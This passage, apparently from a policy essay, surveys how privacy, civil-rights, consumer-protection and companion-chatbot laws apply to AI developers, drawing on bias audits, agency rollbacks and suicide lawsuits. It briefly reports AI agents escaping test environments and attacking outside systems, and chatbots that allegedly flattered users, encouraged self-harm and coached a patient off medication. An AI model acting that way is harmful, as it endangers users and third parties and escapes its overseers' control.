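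The Board wrote that regulators can fine a developer that trained a model unlawfully or order it to delete data. If milder measures wouldn't be enough, they can order it to erase the model. This gives them far more direct power over a developer than anything in *Mobley*.

Decisions since then suggest that developers can often satisfy the law. In a preliminary ruling in May 2025, a German appeals court in Cologne refused to stop Meta from training AI on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts. It accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest, partly because Meta let users object and took steps to make the data harder to link to individuals. In copyright cases, courts have disagreed about whether a model's weights contain copies of its training data. In November 2025 a Munich court held that OpenAI's models had stored song lyrics in their parameters, while a London judge held that the image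 model Stable Diffusion didn't store copies of the pictures it had learned from.

### American privacy law mostly exempts the web

The United States has no general federal privacy statute. About twenty states have their own, and these typically exclude "publicly available" information. Definitions vary but usually cover government records and information that people themselves have made available to the general public. Much of a language model's training text comes from public web pages, so a large part of it may fall outside these laws, whether or not the training was fair.

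California has gone furthest in applying its privacy law to models. A 2024 amendment, AB 1008, clarified that personal information can exist in "abstract digital formats", including AI systems capable of outputting it. A Californian could therefore ask a developer to delete personal information from a model as well as from a database, though it is unclear how a developer would do so without retraining the model. Another law, AB 2013, requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data, including whether it contains personal information.

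The exclusion for public information still applies, so a model that recites someone's address from a public web page may fall outside both California's privacy law and SB 53. If the address came from users' private conversations with a chatbot, the privacy law is much more likely to apply. But people generally can't sue under it except over certain data breaches, so they would have to persuade the state to act.

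Consumer protection law has occasionally reached model training. In 2021 Everalbum, a photo-storage company, settled Federal Trade Commission charges that it had misled users about facial recognition and the deletion of their photos. The settlement required it to delete the models it had built with users' photos. The case rested on promises Everalbum had made to its own users, but a developer has usually made no promise to a person whose blog post ends up in its training set.

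### Evidence that bias starts upstream

Civil rights law reaches the vendor but not the company that trains the model. Whether this matters depends on where the bias comes from. The most direct evidence comes from audits in which researchers change only the name on a résumé.

In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (2024), Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan tested three models that measure how closely a résumé matches a job description. They used more than 500 real résumés, more than 500 job descriptions from nine occupations, and 120 names associated with Black or white men or women. The models favoured white-associated names in 85.1 percent of tests and women's names in 11.1 percent. All three were built from the same general-purpose model, Mistral 7B, so a customer who switched between them might not have escaped the bias.

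Other audits find smaller effects that don't always run in the same direction. In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (2025), Jiafu An and colleagues had models score about 361,000 fictitious résumés. The models scored women higher than comparable men, but Black men lower than comparable white men. The researchers estimated that these differences would change a candidate's chance of being hired by roughly one to three percentage points.

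These audits show that changing only a name can change a model's response, which is hard to blame on an employer's choice of criteria. They don't measure outcomes in real hiring, where a vendor may remove names before the model sees a résumé. They also don't show that language models in general favour white men, so a developer would have to test each new model to find out which groups it favours.

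### When every employer makes the same mistake

A shared model can also do harm that no single employer's statistics would show. Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject a qualified candidate with probability 0.2. If their errors are independent, the probability that all ten reject the same candidate is 0.2^10, or about one in ten million. Among a million qualified candidates, we would expect all ten to reject 0.1 people.

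Now suppose all ten use the same model and make identical errors. All ten then wrongly reject the same 200,000 of the million candidates.

| How ten employers choose software | Expected number shut out by all ten, per million |
|---|---|
| Ten models with independent errors | 0.1 |
| Five models, each used by two employers | 320 |
| Two models, each used by five employers | 40,000 |
| One model used by all ten | 200,000 |

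In every row, each employer wrongly rejects 20 percent of qualified candidates, and the average candidate receives two wrongful rejections. The rows differ in how often those rejections fall on the same people. A disparate impact claim against one employer compares that employer's selection rates, so it can't show this difference. If the excluded people don't share a protected trait, for example because the model gives low scores to an unusual résumé format, they may have no discrimination claim.

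Real models fall between the extremes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), by Elliot Kim and colleagues, compared more than 350 models. On one widely used set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. With four options per question, wrong answers picked at random would match about a third of the time. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but so did larger and more accurate models from different companies. Buying from a competitor might therefore help less as models improve.

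In an earlier study of commercial software for recognising text, images and speech, Connor Toups and colleagues (2023) likewise found that all available products failed on some of the same inputs, and that improvements in individual products rarely changed this. Neither study followed real job applicants. Employers want different things and weigh the software's advice differently, so the fully shared case is an upper limit.

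### How much depends on the employer?

Defenders of rules on use can reply that much of the bias in these studies comes from how someone set up the model. Workday makes a similar argument about its customers, who it says "maintain full control of their hiring processes" (The Spokesman-Review, *AI weeds out older and minority job applicants, lawsuit against Workday claims*).

With the same model, an employer's choice of cutoff can make a large difference to the ratio between two groups' selection rates. Suppose a model's scores for two equally qualified groups follow the same bell curve, except that one group's average is a tenth of a standard deviation lower, a small gap. An employer that interviews the top half of the favoured group will interview 46 percent of the other, a ratio of 92 percent. If it interviews only the top 1 percent of the favoured group, the ratio falls to about 76 percent,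 below the four-fifths line.

The instructions a model receives can also affect bias. Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks, in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), gave models hiring tasks in which simple prompts produced little bias. They then added details a real employer might include, such as a description of the company's culture and an instruction to accept only the best candidates. Interview rates for otherwise identical candidates then differed by up to 12 percent, favouring Black over white candidates and women over men. The models stayed the same, so this supports the defenders' view that the setting can bring out a bias.

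But telling the models not to discriminate, which a careful employer would try first, often failed in the realistic settings. Karvonen and Marks had more success by altering the models' internal processing to suppress the signals for race and gender, which usually brought the gap below 1 percent. An employer with the expertise could do this to a model whose weights it can download, but only the developer can do it to a closed model that the employer rents over the internet.

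## Who enforces the other laws since 2025?

Wiener's division of labour depends on somebody enforcing the laws outside the catastrophe statutes. Since 2025, federal agencies have largely stopped enforcing one of the most relevant, the ban on practices with an unjustified disparate impact. This matters a great deal for AI because bias in a model is usually unintended. If a hiring model marks down Black applicants because of patterns in its training text, a claim of intentional discrimination will probably fail.

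The change began with Executive Order 14281 of 23 April 2025. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Landmark Order to Restore Equality of Opportunity* (2025), the president told all agencies to give disparate impact enforcement a low priority. He also told the attorney general to repeal or amend the disparate impact rules under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which covers programmes that receive federal money, and ordered a review of pending investigations, lawsuits and consent judgments. But a president can't repeal a statute by order, so the remaining protection differs by field.

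| Agency | Guidance | Cases | Rules | What the statute still forbids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal Employment Opportunity Commission | Removed advice on AI and disability | Closed most charges based only on disparate impact | Preparing to rescind its 1978 guidelines on hiring tests | Unjustified disparate impact in employment |
| Department of Justice | – | Won't pursue disparate impact under Title VI | Rescinded its Title VI disparate impact provisions | Intentional discrimination in federally funded programmes |
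| Consumer Financial Protection Bureau | – | Won't use disparate impact in lending cases | Removed the "effects test" | Discrimination in lending, though the bureau now denies that this includes disparate impact |
| Federal Trade Commission | – | Set aside its order against Rytr, an AI writing service | – | Unfair or deceptive business practices |

### Employment

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) enforces Title VII. In May 2023 it advised employers to compare how often AI hiring tools selected people from different groups. It also told them they were responsible for a vendor's tool and couldn't rely on the vendor's own studies of the tool's effects, according to Mondaq's *EEOC Releases New AI Guidance For Employers* (2023).

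According to Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), the EEOC has since removed a 2022 document on AI and disability and cut the jobs of many in-house statisticians and labour economists. The document was non-binding advice, so removing it didn't change anyone's legal duties. The loss of staff probably matters more, because disparate impact cases depend on statistics.

In September 2025 the EEOC told its staff to close, by the end of the month, all pending charges based solely on unintentional discrimination, with limited exceptions. Bloomberg Law's *EEOC to Close Workers’ Disparate Impact Job Bias Charges* (2025) reports that the workers would get letters allowing them to sue in federal court within 90 days. They kept their claims but lost a free EEOC investigation, and had those 90 days to find a lawyer.

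In June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, went further and concluded that Title VII's disparate impact provisions are unconstitutional as the EEOC had interpreted them (Office of Legal Counsel, 2026). It reasoned that employers who are liable for unequal results will base decisions on race to avoid lawsuits.

The opinion would also make it much easier for employers to defend a practice as necessary for the business. The Office of Legal Counsel would accept any practice that is "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid business purpose, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Opinion Finds EEOC Disparate Impact Liability Guidelines Unconstitutional* (2026). Software that sorts hundreds of applications in minutes is almost always convenient, so few AI hiring tools would fail that test. Courts don't have to follow the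 opinion, but the EEOC is unlikely to bring a case that contradicts it.

The EEOC is also withdrawing the 1978 guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule. In October 2026 it sent the White House a final rule for review that would rescind their interpretive parts and is planned to take effect in January 2027, according to National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (2026). The same month it withdrew 2012 guidance on criminal records, which had warned that blanket exclusions could have a disparate impact, according to National Law Review's *EEOC Rescinds Criminal History Guidance* (2026). Screening software can apply a blanket exclusion to every applicant automatically.

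Two proposals on data could do more lasting damage to private lawsuits. One would end the duty under the 1978 guidelines to keep data for analysing selection by race, sex and ethnicity. The other would end employers' annual reports on the race and sex of their workers. The commissioners voted 2–1 for the second proposal in July 2026 (Bricker, *EEOC Votes To Rescind Data Reporting Requirements*, 2026) and sent a rule to the White House in November (Elletson, *EEOC Plan To Nix Workforce Reports Moves To White House*, 2026). Together, the two proposals could remove the main federal requirement to collect demographic data on applicants, though some state and local requirements would remain.

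In the Workday case, the company says the plaintiffs' expert had no data on ages. If employers also stop recording race and sex, more plaintiffs will lack demographic data.

The EEOC still sues employers, but less often than it used to. By a preliminary count in Littler (2026), it filed about 109 lawsuits in the year to September 2026, compared with a ten-year average of 140, and about 38 percent of its cases included a disability claim. The agency might therefore still help an applicant whom an employer deliberately screens out because of disability, but it probably won't help one whose only evidence is a statistical disparity.

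### Federally funded programmes and lending

Title VI forbids discrimination by race, colour or national origin in federally funded programmes, which include many hospitals, universities and state agencies. The Justice Department's regulations also forbade running a programme in ways that had a discriminatory effect. Department of Justice (2025) rescinded those provisions on 10 December 2025. Some had been in force for more than 50 years, and the department rescinded them without first seeking public comment, according to Pillsbury's *US DOJ Rescinds Disparate Impact Rule*. The Department of Transportation (2026) followed with a similar repeal in June.

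The Justice Department's legal argument is serious. In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), the Supreme Court said that Title VI itself prohibits only intentional discrimination, and that the disparate impact regulations were in "considerable tension" with its earlier decisions. But it also held that private individuals couldn't sue to enforce those regulations, so when the department withdrew them, nobody else could take over enforcement.

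Suppose a state benefits agency that receives federal money uses a frontier model to flag suspicious applications, and the model wrongly flags Black applicants more often than white ones. The federal government could previously have objected to that disparity alone. Now Title VI offers the applicants no remedy unless someone can prove intentional discrimination. This is the clearest gap left by the federal changes since 2025, although state law might fill it in some places.

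In lending, the dispute is about what Congress meant. In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) finalised a rule, effective 21 July, stating that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act doesn't allow disparate impact claims. The rule deleted the "effects test", which dated from 1977 (National Consumer Law Center, *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, 2026). The bureau had received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed (Husch Blackwell, *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*, 2026).

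Borrowers can still sue under the act, but they will have to persuade a judge that the bureau has misread it. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) says it is unclear whether courts will accept the bureau's reading. The Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* may help borrowers, because it requires courts to find a statute's best meaning rather than defer to an agency such as the bureau. The Justice Department cited the decision for that requirement when it repealed the Title VI rules.

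States such as California, Massachusetts and New Jersey keep strict rules on lending discrimination, so a person's protection against a biased lending model now depends more on where they live. Lawsuits over the CFPB's new ECOA rule are likely and could last for years, according to American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot*.

### The Rytr order

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the federal ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. In September 2024 it published a complaint against Rytr, whose AI writing service could produce customer reviews. The FTC claimed that Rytr gave its customers the "means and instrumentalities" to deceive people. Rytr settled by agreeing to an order that banned it from offering AI-generated reviews, and the FTC approved the order in December 2024. The FTC set the order aside a year later, when only two of its five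 seats were filled, both by Republicans, according to Broadband Breakfast (2025).

The theory behind the complaint matters for frontier models because it applies to a company that supplies a tool, even when someone else tells the lie. The FTC didn't abandon it. In the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, the commissioners accept that a supplier can be liable in at least three situations:

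- it gives sellers deceptive marketing material, which they use on consumers;
- its product or service is inherently deceptive;
- it knows, or has reason to know, that a customer will use the product to deceive people.

A frontier developer usually doesn't write its customers' marketing, and a general-purpose model has too many honest uses to be inherently deceptive. A case against the developer would therefore depend on what it knew. Rytr's records showed that some users had generated hundreds or thousands of reviews, but the commissioners found this insufficient. The complaint didn't claim that Rytr knew, or should have known, that users had published the reviews or deceived anyone with them.

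FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson, who had dissented from the original case, argued that the same reasoning would apply equally to the makers of pencils and typewriters. Judge Lin made a similar point about spreadsheets in the Workday case. Ferguson's comparison is too generous to Rytr, since a pencil doesn't compose the review. But he is right that almost any tool can help someone deceive, and requiring knowledge is a sensible way to limit liability. However, that requirement also gives developers some reason not to look closely at what their customers do.

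The FTC also found that the complaint didn't adequately allege that Rytr's service was unfair. A practice is unfair only if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. The complaint hadn't shown that even one false review reached the public. A case about a model's gradual effect on public debate would face a similar difficulty.

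### The FTC turns to the AI companies

The FTC has since begun investigating the risks that OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies pose to consumers. It confirmed on 30 September 2026 that the investigation had been under way since the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. The investigation followed incidents in which the companies' AI agents escaped test environments and attacked outside systems.

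In mid-October the FTC subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for records of safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*, in The News International, reports that each demand ran to more than 50 pages and that Ferguson thinks developers should be liable for hacks by agents they instruct in cybersecurity tests. Keith (2026) noted in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* that when the FTC confirmed the investigation, it hadn't said whether it had found any violation or would take action.

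The FTC's inquiry is compatible with the Rytr decision because it concerns the developers' own conduct and promises rather than their customers'. It shows that ordinary consumer law can reach a frontier developer when the government chooses to apply it. Apart from privacy, though, the reported questions are mostly about agents that escape control, which catastrophe laws already partly cover. The press reports don't mention biased hiring or lending.

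### State attorneys general

States have moved faster than the FTC. On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own state courts under their states' consumer protection laws. All but Arizona's are Republicans, according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). Florida had been the first state to sue the company, in June.

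The main allegations are that ChatGPT encourages self-harm and violence, reinforces delusions and gives dangerous medical advice, and that OpenAI misleads the public about its safety testing. OpenAI replied that it has built strong protections for young users and will keep improving them. It introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August, and Arab News' *Eight US states sue AI giant OpenAI* notes that all of the allegations may date from before then.

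These suits also deal with dangers usually left to catastrophe laws. The states complain about AI agents that hacked other companies, and Idaho alleges "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse". Arkansas wants a court to restrict advanced AI testing and the development of self-improving models until OpenAI adds safeguards, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI Sued by 8 States Over ChatGPT Safety Concerns*. SB 53, California's law on frontier models, doesn't authorise such restrictions. If Arkansas succeeds, a general consumer law will have imposed a tougher limit on a frontier developer than SB 53 does.

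The states' best precedent is their campaign against Meta. In 2023, 42 attorneys general took part in litigation against the company over harm to young people. In August 2026, Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement that ended a trial over teenage social media addiction and included stronger child-safety measures. The claims against OpenAI are still unproven. If those cases take as long, they won't finish until about 2029.

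The attorneys general's resources are harder to judge. At least six states have used outside law firms to sue technology companies, according to PYMNTS's *Eight States Bring Parallel Lawsuits Against OpenAI Over Safety Issues*. This suggests that such cases can strain an office's staff, although an office may also hire a firm for its expertise. A case about biased hiring would need statisticians as well as lawyers.

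Attorneys general also choose their cases politically. Child safety has support in both parties, but they disagree about disparate impact. A Republican attorney general who sues over a chatbot's advice to teenagers may not want to sue over its ranking of Black applicants. Democratic states are more likely to bring such a case, but none of the eight suits is from California, New York or Illinois, the states with catastrophe laws. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, told TheWrap in September that his office was looking closely at OpenAI and Anthropic.

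### Private plaintiffs

People can also sue for themselves, and in discrimination cases private plaintiffs have achieved more against AI vendors than the federal agencies have. More than 15,000 people have joined the age discrimination claim against Workday, and SafeRent changed its scoring after tenants sued. Neither case depended on an agency taking it up. OpenAI faces dozens of private suits, including several over psychological crises and suicides. But three obstacles limit what such suits can do about rights and societal harms.

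Many companies require customers or workers to settle disputes individually before a private arbitrator. In *Epic Systems v. Lewis* (2018), the Supreme Court upheld such clauses even when they stop employees from suing together, which rules out class actions, the usual way to pursue small claims. But the Court held in *EEOC v. Waffle House* (2002) that a worker's arbitration agreement doesn't bind the EEOC, because the agency never signed it. The EEOC's retreat is therefore worst for workers bound by these clauses, who most need an agency to sue for them.

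The second obstacle is proving injury. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit bureau had wrongly marked thousands of people as possible terrorists. The Supreme Court let 1,853 of them recover damages because the bureau had sent their reports to other businesses, but not the other 6,332, whose reports it hadn't sent out. A person whose medical history is stored in a model's weights but has never appeared in an answer looks more like the second group. State courts can be less strict about injury, and a state attorney general doesn't need to show a personal injury of this kind.

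The last obstacle is that rejected applicants can rarely see how a model ranked them or anyone else. Public agencies used to make up for some of this with subpoenas, statisticians and compulsory reports from employers. Private lawsuits can replace the agencies' lawyers fairly well, but they are much worse at replacing the information the agencies gathered.

### Would the enforcers of catastrophe laws do better?

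When other laws are weakly enforced, the first response should be to strengthen their enforcement. A legislature can fund a civil rights agency, give people a right to sue, or require employers to keep data without changing its catastrophe law. Critics who want to widen the catastrophe law instead have to show that its enforcers would do better.

In California, the attorney general would enforce a wider SB 53, and already has most of the relevant powers. The office can bring consumer protection cases, and it shares enforcement of the privacy rules with the California Privacy Protection Agency. Widening SB 53 would give the office another ground for suing, but wouldn't by itself add staff. The state's Civil Rights Department knows far more about discrimination, but has no role under the act.

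Illinois would have a similar problem, because developers there report incidents to the attorney general and the emergency management agency. New York is more promising because its new office is in the Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers and could plausibly learn to judge whether a model is biased in lending. Critics have more reason to be wary of a federal version, because an administration that rejects disparate impact would also decide how to enforce a duty on biased models, and could read it as covering only intentional bias.

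The better argument for a wider law is that it could produce information that helps enforce other laws. Developers must file their reports under SB 53 whether or not anyone has complained. If they also had to publish how their models rank résumés that differ only in the applicant's name, lawyers and state agencies would have evidence that doesn't depend on federal data collection, and one set of tests could help applicants to thousands of employers.

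California could put that duty in its civil rights rules instead and leave enforcement to the Civil Rights Department. The Civil Rights Council's 2024 draft came close to this with a record-keeping duty for sellers of hiring systems. But the Council dropped that requirement, so moving the duty to another statute wouldn't remove the political resistance to it. Published tests also wouldn't give the people in the benefits example a claim against the state agency, because such a claim would require a state law against disparate impact in public programmes.

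## Can separate statutes fill the gap, as with companion chatbots?

State legislatures have passed separate laws on companion chatbots, a source of harm that catastrophe laws leave out, and no state had to widen a catastrophe law to do so. Companion chatbots are conversational AI systems that sustain a human-like relationship with their users. Several teenagers and adults have killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots. SB 53 doesn't cover these deaths because its threshold is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries in a single incident. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five*, a guide to Connecticut's new law, lists nine states with rules on companion chatbots by mid-2026. DLA Piper's *Unpacking SB5* (2026) counted seven a few weeks earlier.

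### The Garcia and Raine lawsuits

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, an app that lets users talk to invented characters. In October 2024, his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, and Google, which had helped to fund it. Her claims included product liability, negligence, wrongful death and deceptive trade practices, according to *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech*.

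Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. He first used ChatGPT for schoolwork and later talked to it about suicide. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that ChatGPT had given him detailed suicide instructions and that the company had put profit ahead of children's safety. His father says in CBS News' *California family pushes for AI chatbot protections after son's death* that Adam mentioned suicide 250 to 270 times over seven months, and that ChatGPT's replies mentioned it about 1,300 times.

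Thubron reports in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* that OpenAI denies responsibility, arguing that Raine misused the chatbot and broke its terms of service, which forbid asking for advice about self-harm. The company also claims that he had told ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts going back to age 11, and that the complaint quotes the chats selectively. The logs are sealed, so outsiders can't check either side's account.

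### Is a chatbot a product?

Under strict product liability, a company must pay for injuries caused by a defective product even if it took reasonable care. The Raines argue that ChatGPT was defective because it was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect. But strict liability covers products, not services, and courts have typically treated software as a service, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026).

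Judge Anne Conway gave the first important answer in May 2025 by letting most of Garcia's claims go ahead. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) explains that she treated the chatbot as a product because the claims concerned specific design features. Character Technologies had also argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output. Conway accepted that the company could assert its users' free speech rights, but she wasn't prepared to hold that the output was protected speech.

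Her decision on Google matters more for frontier developers. She let Garcia pursue Google as a component maker because Garcia alleged that Google had played a substantial part in integrating its models into the app. A developer that only sells access to a model could still argue that it played no such part. The companies settled in January 2026, so no jury or appeals court tested any of this.

OpenAI still disputes that ChatGPT is a product. In San Francisco, where the California courts have grouped a dozen cases against the company, including *Raine*, it has described ChatGPT as a "software based service". The court there doesn't seem to have ruled on the question yet. *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (Field, 2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI told a federal court in Florida that ChatGPT can't be a product, in suits over a mass shooting at Florida State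 University. If OpenAI wins this argument, plaintiffs can still claim negligence, but they will have to show that the company was careless.

A case against Meta and YouTube has encouraged plaintiffs. In March 2026 a California jury found the companies liable for harm to a young user, and in June the judge upheld the verdict. Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation* (2026) reports that she distinguished harm from a platform's design features, which could make the companies liable, from harm caused by the content on it. That distinction is harder to draw for a chatbot, because its flattery is both a result of its design and part of what it writes, whereas endless scrolling is separate from the posts themselves.

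These lawsuits challenge training decisions that most laws in this field don't cover. The San Francisco plaintiffs allege that OpenAI designed GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, to please its users and released it without enough testing. A suit from October 2026 also relies on OpenAI's rulebook for its models. Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old with epilepsy, died after ChatGPT allegedly planned her withdrawal from her seizure medication. Her parents' lawyers say the rulebook firmly forbids reproducing copyrighted text but gives less weight to its guidance on medical advice, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*. The allegations are unproven, but they show how plaintiffs can use a developer's published rules as evidence against it.

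### California's SB 243

California's companion chatbot bill, SB 243, dates from 30 January 2025, about three months after Garcia sued, according to AGORA's *California SB-243 (Companion chatbots)*. Newsom signed it on 13 October 2025, and it took effect at the start of 2026. Its duties fall on the "operator", meaning anyone who makes a companion chatbot platform available to a user in California. Under California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), the enacted text, an operator must:

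- tell users that they are talking to an AI, if a reasonable person might otherwise think it was human;
- maintain and publish a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, which must include referring users in crisis to a hotline or similar service;
- warn users that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors;
- report to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention every year from 1 July 2027, with the number of crisis referrals and a description of its protocols.

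When the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also tell the user that they are talking to an AI and, at least every three hours, remind them of this and suggest a break. It must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct.

People injured by a violation of SB 243 can sue for an injunction, legal fees, and the greater of their actual damages or $1,000 per violation. They don't have to wait for an agency to act, which makes the law easier to enforce than SB 53. Like SB 53, SB 243 leaves other legal duties in place, so an operator can't defeat a product liability claim simply by complying with it.

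The legislature weakened SB 243 before passing it. A July 2025 analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee describes a version that required regular outside audits and made operators prevent chatbots from rewarding users at unpredictable intervals, as slot machines do to keep people playing. The final act contains neither requirement. Its protections for minors apply only when the operator knows a user is a minor, and it doesn't require operators to check ages, so they have some reason not to find out. The day he signed SB 243, Newsom vetoed AB 1064, which would have barred companies from offering children companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms.

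### New York and the laws of 2026

New York passed its companion law in May 2025 as part of the state budget, several months before California. It is shorter and has no special rules for minors, but all users get its reminders. The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day for violations, and users can't sue under the law, according to Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*.

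Connecticut's SB 5, which Morrison Foerster (2026) dates to 27 May 2026, regulates chatbot behavior much more closely. Its text (Connecticut General Assembly, *An Act Concerning Online Safety*, 2026) bars romantic interactions with minors and requires measures against manipulative techniques meant to prolong a minor's use, such as excessive praise or pretending to feel lonely when the user wants to leave. These rules apply if the operator knows or "has reason to believe" that the user is under 18.

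| | California | New York | Connecticut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 5 November 2025 | 1 January 2027 |
| Repeated reminders that the chatbot isn't human | Every three hours, for known minors | At the start and every three hours, for everyone | If users could mistake it for a human: hourly for minors, every three hours for adults, or a permanent notice |
| Crisis protocol | Suicide and self-harm | Suicide and self-harm | Suicide, self-harm and imminent violence |
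| Limits on emotional manipulation of minors | None | None | Yes |
| Annual reports to the state | From July 2027 | None | None |
| Who can sue under the law | Injured users | Attorney general | Attorney general |

The Future of Privacy Forum finds similar provisions in several other states. Washington, for example, also restricts manipulative techniques aimed at minors, and Idaho, Nebraska and Georgia require tools that let parents manage screen time or account settings.

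In 2025, a bipartisan group of U.S. senators introduced the GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors and require companies to verify users' ages. Another 2025 bill, the AI LEAD Act, would define AI systems as products and let people sue developers over defective designs. This would settle the main question in *Raine* by statute, and could also cover other injuries from AI models.

China regulates human-like AI services nationally, under rules that took effect on 15 July 2026. The draft that its internet regulator published in December 2025 called for reminders after two hours of use and required a human to take over when a user threatened suicide. Under the draft, training data should also reflect "core socialist values". China's approach covers training more directly than the American state laws do, but it also shows how a government could use power over training to control what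 a chatbot says about politics.

### Do the laws reach general-purpose models?

Raine used ChatGPT as a study aid before he confided in it, so a law limited to products sold as companions would not have covered his case. SB 243 instead covers systems capable of meeting a user's social needs and sustaining a relationship over multiple interactions, except bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity. It probably covers ChatGPT, which remembers earlier conversations and is used for much more than work.

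But this isn't certain. The Future of Privacy Forum warns in *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* that companies may struggle to tell whether general-purpose products fall within the definition. Lawyers at Crowell & Moring worry that it may be broad enough to cover ordinary website chatbots and virtual assistants. New York's definition is narrower in one way, because the system must be designed to simulate a human-like relationship, including by asking unprompted questions about the user's feelings, so a developer could argue that it designed its assistant for other purposes.

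When a developer runs its own chatbot, as OpenAI does, it is also the operator, so SB 243's duties apply to it directly. But if a small company builds a companion app on another company's frontier model, the operator is the app company. The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims reads the act this way and suggests that operators may need to amend their contracts with chatbot vendors. A small app company may lack the bargaining power to get a large developer to agree.

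Connecticut's rules explicitly exclude anyone who supplies a model to another company, to the extent that the supplier doesn't "solely determine" how the model interacts with users. Even a developer that shares those decisions with the app company could therefore claim the exclusion. Companion laws thus have the same gap as hiring software laws, except that the largest chatbot companies mostly run their own models.

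None of the three state laws in the table regulates training directly. An operator could comply with SB 243 by adding a filter that detects suicidal messages and shows a hotline number, without changing the model. Connecticut's law comes closest, because it bars operators from "optimizing user engagement" in ways that disregard its protections for minors. A company that trains its chatbot on users' approval might have to change that process, since people tend to approve of flattery. But the duty covers only minors, and a company could use a different model for them.

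### Have the laws made chatbots safer?

No good published evidence yet shows whether these laws have reduced self-harm. Operators don't have to send California their first reports until after July 2027, and the number of crisis referrals will be hard to interpret. A rise could mean that the company has got better at detecting distress, has more users in distress, or just has more users. Without outside audits, no independent party has to check how often the protocol fails.

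Companies have changed their products, but mostly in ways that lawsuits and bad publicity could explain just as well. Thubron reports that OpenAI stopped ChatGPT from discussing suicide with users under 18 after the Raines sued. Character.AI ended open-ended chats for minors in November 2025, before SB 243 took effect. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from its consumer app in February 2026, but it had also faced many complaints that the model was too agreeable. Researchers could isolate the laws' effect by comparing how the same chatbots respond to simulated teenagers in states with and without such laws, as long as companies don't apply one state's rules everywhere.

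The statutes also follow particular tragedies closely. SB 243 deals with suicide and sexual content, but not with dangerous medical advice. Even if Wan had lived in California, the law's self-harm protocol probably wouldn't have covered a plan to reduce her medication, because by her parents' account she wasn't trying to harm herself. SB 243 also doesn't require a protocol for users who threaten someone else. Connecticut added one for imminent violence after families sued OpenAI over a murder.

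### Would a harm without named victims get a law?

Legislatures acted quickly once they had a case to respond to. Newsom signed SB 243 less than three years after OpenAI released ChatGPT and less than a year after Garcia sued. The delay is longer if counted from 2017, when the AI companion app Replika came out, but even that was faster than the response to biased hiring software. Amazon discovered in 2015 that its hiring system was biased against women, and California's civil rights rules on such software took effect ten years later.

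Chatbot laws had political advantages that hiring rules lacked. A grieving parent can tell legislators what happened and show them the chatbot conversations, while a rejected job applicant may not know that a model ranked her. Protecting children also appeals to both parties. SB 243 passed even though industry groups such as TechNet opposed it.

Connecticut's SB 5 addresses several harms in one act. It restricts what companion chatbots may do with minors, but employers that use automated hiring or promotion software mainly have to give notice, and don't have to conduct bias audits or risk assessments. A broader AI bill had collapsed the year before after Governor Ned Lamont threatened a veto. SB 5 also protects whistleblowers who report catastrophic risks, which shows that legislators can put catastrophic and other harms in one bill without giving them a common definition or the same duties.

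Legislators do sometimes pass laws to address harms without identifiable victims. SB 5 requires large providers of generative AI to attach data to images and other content showing that AI made or altered it, which may help the public even if nobody can prove an injury. Lamont also signed a privacy act that regulates data brokers and pricing based on personal data. These examples count against the view that legislators respond only to deaths. But labeling images and notifying job applicants don't stop a model from persuading people or make it less biased.

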